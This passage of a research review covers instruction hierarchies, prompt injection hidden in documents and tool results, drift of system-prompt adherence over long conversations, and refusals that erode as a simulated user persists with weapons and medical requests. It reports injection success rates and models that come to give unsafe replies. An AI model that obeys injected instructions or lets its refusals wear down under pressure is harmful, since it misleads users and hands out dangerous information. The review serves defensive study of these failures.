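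The ranking leaves room for attacks in documents partly because the procedure blocks only instructions that conflict with a higher-ranked one. A hidden request for a score of 9 doesn't conflict with a user's request for a review and a score, so a literal reading of the procedure would let it through. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) applies a stricter rule, under which a model may take information from a tool's result but not new instructions.

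Second, the ranking depends on where the document appears in the template. Guo and colleagues instructed their monitor that the later of two conflicting instructions of equal rank wins. This makes sense when a user changes their mind, but if someone pastes a report below a question in the same message, and the model takes the whole message as the user's words, it also favours a command inside the report. In that case, a preference for recent text would be something the developer had asked for.

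Even recent models prioritize the user over tool results less reliably than they prioritize the system message over the user. McCauley and colleagues tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. On average, the models followed the system message over the user 84.6% of the time, but followed the user over a tool result only 69.6% of the time. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. The tests had a single user turn, and *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) argues for going beyond short prompts with just two instructions.

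System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, show rapid progress in agents' resistance to prompt injection. According to the May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, as reported by VentureBeat, attacks on its browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without extra safeguards and 0.5% with them. For Opus 5, released in July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 0% across 129 browser scenarios, and 2.0% after 15 attempts on an outside test. Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model up to then on an external injection benchmark. Some open models are improving too. *RAISED* (2026) notes that Qwen3.8-27B already resists most injections on two agent benchmarks without added defences.

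For the GPT-5.6 models, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports average success rates of 2.9% to 3.8% for injections in material that agents process, far below the 61% in *LongPIBench*. Document length may explain some of the gap, but the tests also differ in other ways. Liu and colleagues put the documents in the user's message for GPT models, where the training to distrust tool results may not apply. Their attacker also sought to bias a judgement rather than cause a forbidden action. McCauley and colleagues found that several models are better at refusing an unauthorised action than at keeping an injected instruction from changing what they write.

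## Do early instructions lose force in a long conversation?

Chat models tend to follow an early instruction less closely as a conversation grows. They also become more likely to comply when a user keeps pursuing a harmful request. Falling attention to the instruction probably explains part of the first problem, but recent messages may contribute as much by giving the model something else to imitate.

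### Drift within eight rounds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of a chat model talk to each other for eight rounds. One copy played the user and the other was tested, and each had its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". The researchers then went back to each round, replaced the user's message with a fixed question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and had the tested model answer it. A short program scored each answer from 0 to 1. For the French prompt, the score was the estimated probability that the answer was in French.

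One study tested models with 100 system prompts, which covered languages, characters, answer formats, facts to remember and multiple-choice responses. In 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B Chat's adherence to its system prompts fell significantly as the conversations went on. GPT-3.5's adherence fell less, by about 10%.

The tested Llama model also began to follow the instruction given to the other copy, the simulated user. It had never seen that instruction and could only have picked it up from the other copy's messages. In the paper's example, the simulated user is instructed to be joyful, and the researchers check whether the tested model starts to describe a disappointing experience joyfully. In a further test, the researchers left the simulated user's system prompt empty and concluded that a competing instruction did not cause the drift.

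### Drift in newer models

Current models drift too, at least when they play a character. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play a student with symptoms of ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 messages. After every four messages, the same four models rated the latest ones on an 18-item symptom questionnaire with a maximum score of 54.

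The researchers compared several methods of slowing the drift. Each method inserted a message that the model saw only while writing its next reply. The table shows scores averaged over 200 conversations per condition. The last column covers the period after the second rating, when the inserted messages could first have an effect.

| Inserted message | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
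|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder, three times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full character description, three times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Advice on the behaviours that had changed, as needed | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Reminders helped only briefly. When the researchers repeated the full description, the score rose by 0.8 points on average by the next rating. Without a reminder, it fell by 5.2 points between ratings, though that figure includes the steep decline at the start. Reminding a model only after it drifted worked no better overall than reminding it on a fixed schedule.

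The tailored advice may look better than it was, because another model wrote it using the questionnaire items that determined the score. The ratings may also exaggerate the drift, because the judges saw only the latest four messages. A student who had already described losing their homework and then changed the subject would appear to have fewer symptoms.

Leins and colleagues cite *We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Robinette, Hard and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that models of several architectures follow instructions less well in longer conversations. Remedies such as repeating the instruction or summarizing the conversation improved compliance by up to 79%. *LongIns* (Gavin, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested models on single long prompts, in which they had to find the wrong answers in a list of questions. Most did better when the instruction appeared beside every question than when it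 appeared once at the start.

Drift may eventually level off. Leins and colleagues mention work by Dongre and colleagues (2025) in which it did, but their own models were still drifting at the 28th message. They suggest that a user with a task to finish may keep bringing up the original goal, whereas the friend in their conversations never restated the student's character.

### Attention to the system prompt

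Li and colleagues suspected that dilution causes the drift. They tracked one attention head in Llama 2 7B through 12 conversations. The system prompt's share of attention stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between replies. Under uniform attention, the share would decline smoothly with every token, whoever wrote it. The researchers suggest that the other speaker's text disrupts the pattern more than the model's own because it is less like what the model would have written.

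They also compared this model with its chat version. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing how post-training affects drift. The chat version gave a larger share of its attention to the system prompt, but that share still fell over the conversation. They conclude that RLHF reduces drift but does not eliminate it. However, they measured only attention, in one pair of models, so the comparison does not show that the base model drifts faster.

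To test whether attention matters, Li and colleagues increased it directly. Their method, split-softmax, takes the system prompt's share of each head's attention and raises it to a power *k* between 0 and 1:

new share = (old share)^*k*

The other tokens divide what remains in the same proportions as before. If *k* is 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%, and a share of 25% becomes 50%. The method therefore increases the share by the largest factor when the share has fallen furthest.

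In Llama 2 70B Chat, split-softmax made the model follow its system prompt more closely, but the model did worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Repeating the system prompt before users' messages had a similar trade-off. When the two methods lowered MMLU scores equally, split-softmax worked better early in the conversation and repetition worked better later. Repetition also takes up space in the context window.

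### A theorem on forgetting

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) measures forgetting in a model's activations rather than in its replies. (The name comes from a physics theorem about how little a black hole retains of the matter that formed it.) Xiang gives a model two different prompts, each followed by identical text, so any remaining difference in the activations must come from the prompts.

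A prompt can affect a later token by two routes. The later token may attend to the prompt directly, or it may attend to a token in between that has already absorbed information from the prompt. Xiang calls the second route relay. Under certain conditions, the two routes together obey this limit:

difference after *t* tokens ≤ *C* × *P* × (*L* + ln *t*)^(*L* − 1) ÷ *t*

*P* is the length of the longer prompt, *L* is the number of layers, and *C* is a constant that depends on the model's weights. Dividing by *t* reflects dilution, and the logarithm allows for relay, which slows the decline but cannot stop it. The difference must eventually shrink almost in inverse proportion to distance.

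The theorem covers transformers that use softmax attention over the whole context and normalize the activations before each attention layer, which also keeps the attention scores within fixed limits. It also assumes that activations never come too close to zero before normalization, because normalizing them would then magnify tiny differences. Xiang checked this assumption on texts of up to 1,024 tokens but did not prove it. The theorem does not apply to layers that attend only to a sliding window of recent text or that keep a running summary, so it does not cover hybrids such as Kimi K3.

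At realistic lengths, the limit is too high to predict anything. For a model with 12 layers and 1,000 tokens of text, (12 + ln 1,000)^11 ÷ 1,000 is about 100 billion, even before multiplying by *C* and *P*. The constant is also enormous in trained models, because some tokens receive millions of times as much attention as others. For a 30-token prompt, Xiang's estimates imply that the limit would become useful only after hundreds of millions of tokens, while the measurements stopped at about 2,000.

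### How quickly the trace fades

The measured differences shrank with distance *t* approximately as a power law, *t*^(−*α*), so a larger exponent *α* means faster forgetting. Beyond the first few layers, the exponents were about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained models with the same architecture. A tenfold increase in distance leaves 25% of the difference if the exponent is 0.6 and 45% if it is 0.35.

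Xiang tested Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with 0.16 to 1.5 billion parameters. The effect of replacing a sentence with an unrelated one started larger than the effect of changing a single word, but the two faded at almost the same rate.

Training speeds up forgetting by weakening relay. In every layer but the first of an untrained Pythia model, relay accounted for 73% to 97% of the difference that remained late in the text, and it barely declined in the deepest layers. In the 160-million-parameter model, the change came between roughly 0.3 and 1 billion tokens of pretraining. Attention sinks appeared later, so they could not have started the change.

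The untrained models had random weights and the trained ones were base models, so comparing their exponents shows the effect of pretraining but not of post-training. Xiang leaves open whether the system prompt's influence fades at a different rate in a model trained on dialogue.

The measurements also make the evidence from Li and colleagues harder to interpret. In the fully trained Pythia model, much of the attention on the prompt went to sinks such as the first token, which carried no information specific to that prompt, so attention was a poor guide to how much the model retained. A fall in the share of attention on a system prompt may therefore be partly due to changes in such a sink rather than the model losing the instruction.

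### What it costs to boost the prompt

If dilution causes the forgetting, cancelling the dilution should preserve the prompt's trace. Xiang raised the attention scores of prompt tokens by an amount that grew with the logarithm of the context's length. This nearly stopped the trace's decline in the untrained Pythia model. In the trained model, the exponent of the decline in the last measured layer fell from 0.65 to 0.25.

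The boost worsened the model's predictions, as measured by perplexity (the exponential of the average NLL per token). The table also includes a control that applied the boost to a passage of the same length just after the prompt.

| Strength of boost | Exponent, prompt boosted | Perplexity, prompt boosted | Exponent, control | Perplexity, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | – | 0.65 | – |
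| Half | 0.48 | +2.6% | 0.63 | +1.3% |
| Full | 0.25 | +16.1% | 0.53 | +10.3% |

A half-strength boost slows the fading of the trace much more than the control does, and it raises perplexity only slightly. The text after the prompt was unrelated to it, so extra attention to the prompt was likely to harm prediction. In a small preliminary test with text the model had generated from the prompt, the full boost raised perplexity by only 8.3%. Tuning the boost separately for each attention head stopped the trace from fading but more than doubled perplexity.

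Xiang also tested the method on chat models with a system prompt that required them to answer only in French. In replies of 2,048 tokens, a half-strength boost raised the share written entirely in French from 31% to 94% for Qwen2.5 0.5B. The 1.5B model started at 84% and reached 94% to 100%, depending on the boost. But the share of its outputs that discussed the instruction itself in their second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%, partly because the test forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended.

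Without a boost, 78% of eight-turn conversations with natural endings stayed in French throughout, compared with 84% and 91% at two mild boost strengths. A constant boost of the same average size did about as well. With only 32 conversations per condition, these differences could be due to chance.

Developers can also keep lasting instructions separate from the rest of the conversation. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a small classifier to recognize such instructions and puts them at the front of every prompt. The system then adds only the earlier exchanges that seem relevant to the latest message. Without the separate instructions, its adherence score fell from 8.18 to 1.95. Much of that drop may have occurred because the system left the original instruction out of the prompt as irrelevant.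 The result is a good reason to keep instructions when shortening a conversation, but it does not show how fast an instruction loses force while it is still in the prompt.

### Refusals under sustained pressure

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested whether models keep refusing harmful requests when a user persists. A second copy of each model played the user and spent the whole conversation seeking either medical advice that should come from a professional or dangerous information about weapons. A separate classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

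The researchers counted both speakers' messages as turns, so the 11th turn is the model's sixth reply. Up to that point, they generated two alternative messages at each turn and followed every branch of the resulting tree. For longer conversations, they sampled single paths. The table shows the share of replies labelled safe.

| Model and request | First reply | Turn 11 | Turn 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
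| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

In one tree for Llama 3.2 3B with the medical request, the safe share fell from nearly 100% in the opening turns to about 45% by turn 11. The next 90 turns lowered the rates by only another 16 to 23 points.

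The simulated user's messages became safer on average while the model's replies became less safe, so increasingly explicit requests do not explain the decline in safety. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier requests and concessions influence later replies. They warn that accumulated context may not be the only cause, since a message the classifier rates as harmless can still indirectly serve the harmful aim. Length, repetition and the model's earlier replies also changed together. The study used only two requests and one automated judge, so it shows that such a decline can happen but not how common it is.

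OpenAI had already acknowledged a similar problem in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), which warned that parts of ChatGPT's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that breaks its own rules. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reported that OpenAI was working on safeguards that would hold up over long conversations.

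That October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said the updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. That single figure doesn't establish whether replies still become less safe as a conversation continues. OpenAI later gave ChatGPT summaries of safety-relevant context and reported that, with GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 52% in cases involving harm to others.

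### Fading instructions or new examples?

An early instruction could lose force because it is far away, or because the model imitates recent messages, as it does in a many-shot jailbreak. The success of reminders is consistent with both explanations, because a reminder brings the instruction closer and also places it after the messages the model might imitate. Boosting attention to the system prompt doesn't separate the two explanations either, because it also takes attention away from recent messages.

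The best evidence that early instructions lose force comes from Xiang's experiment. The same text follows both prompts, so imitation cannot explain why the difference between them shrinks. But the experiment measured activations in small base models, and an instruction's effect on activations may weaken and still be strong enough for a model to follow the instruction.

In Li and colleagues' test, the model picked up a hidden instruction from the other speaker's behaviour, which is the clearest sign of imitation. Imitation can also keep a model following an instruction. Xiang let models continue freely from a prompt. After 512 tokens, a simple classifier could identify the prompt's language from a few words of output with 81% to 84% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, but the prompt's details and style were no longer detectable. Inside the model, the trace of the language faded about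 as fast as that of a single changed word, so the text itself must have preserved the language. Each French sentence makes another one likely, and a lapse into English could likewise lead to more English.

The fading of early instructions is a poor explanation for the decline in safety, because these models' refusals come mainly from training rather than from an instruction at the start of the conversation. Once a model has given an unsafe reply, imitation of its own earlier replies is a better explanation. Imitation does not explain the first unsafe reply, which usually follows a series of refusals, but chance might. A model with a 10% chance of replying unsafely each turn has a 47% chance of doing so at least once in six turns, and each unsafe reply adds an example for the model to imitate.

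An experiment with steering fits neither explanation neatly. *DIAL* (2026) adjusts a model's activations at every token to make it write about a chosen concept, so the signal does not depend on attention to a distant instruction. Yet the method scored 0.65 points lower over turns 2 to 10 of a conversation than on the same requests asked separately (related tests in the paper use a scale of 0 to 2). Fading attention cannot easily account for the drop, and earlier replies about the concept should have reinforced the steering. But the score also covers fluency and relevance to the request, so the concept itself may have weakened less than the score suggests.

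A better test would keep the conversation's length fixed and change only the model's earlier replies, so that they all follow the instruction in one version and all break it in the other. If distance is what matters, the next reply should be about equally likely to comply in both versions. If imitation matters more, the next reply should be much more likely to comply in the first version. Salmani and Lewis could run a similar test by replacing unsafe replies with refusals partway through a conversation.

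Running the same test on base and chat models would show whether post-training changes either effect. Li and colleagues blame drift on training models to continue text or respond to single messages, which doesn't match open-ended conversation, but they did not test this explanation. Post-training on longer conversations can help. Leins and colleagues cite Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), who reduced inconsistency by more than 55% using reinforcement learning over many turns, with rewards for staying in character.
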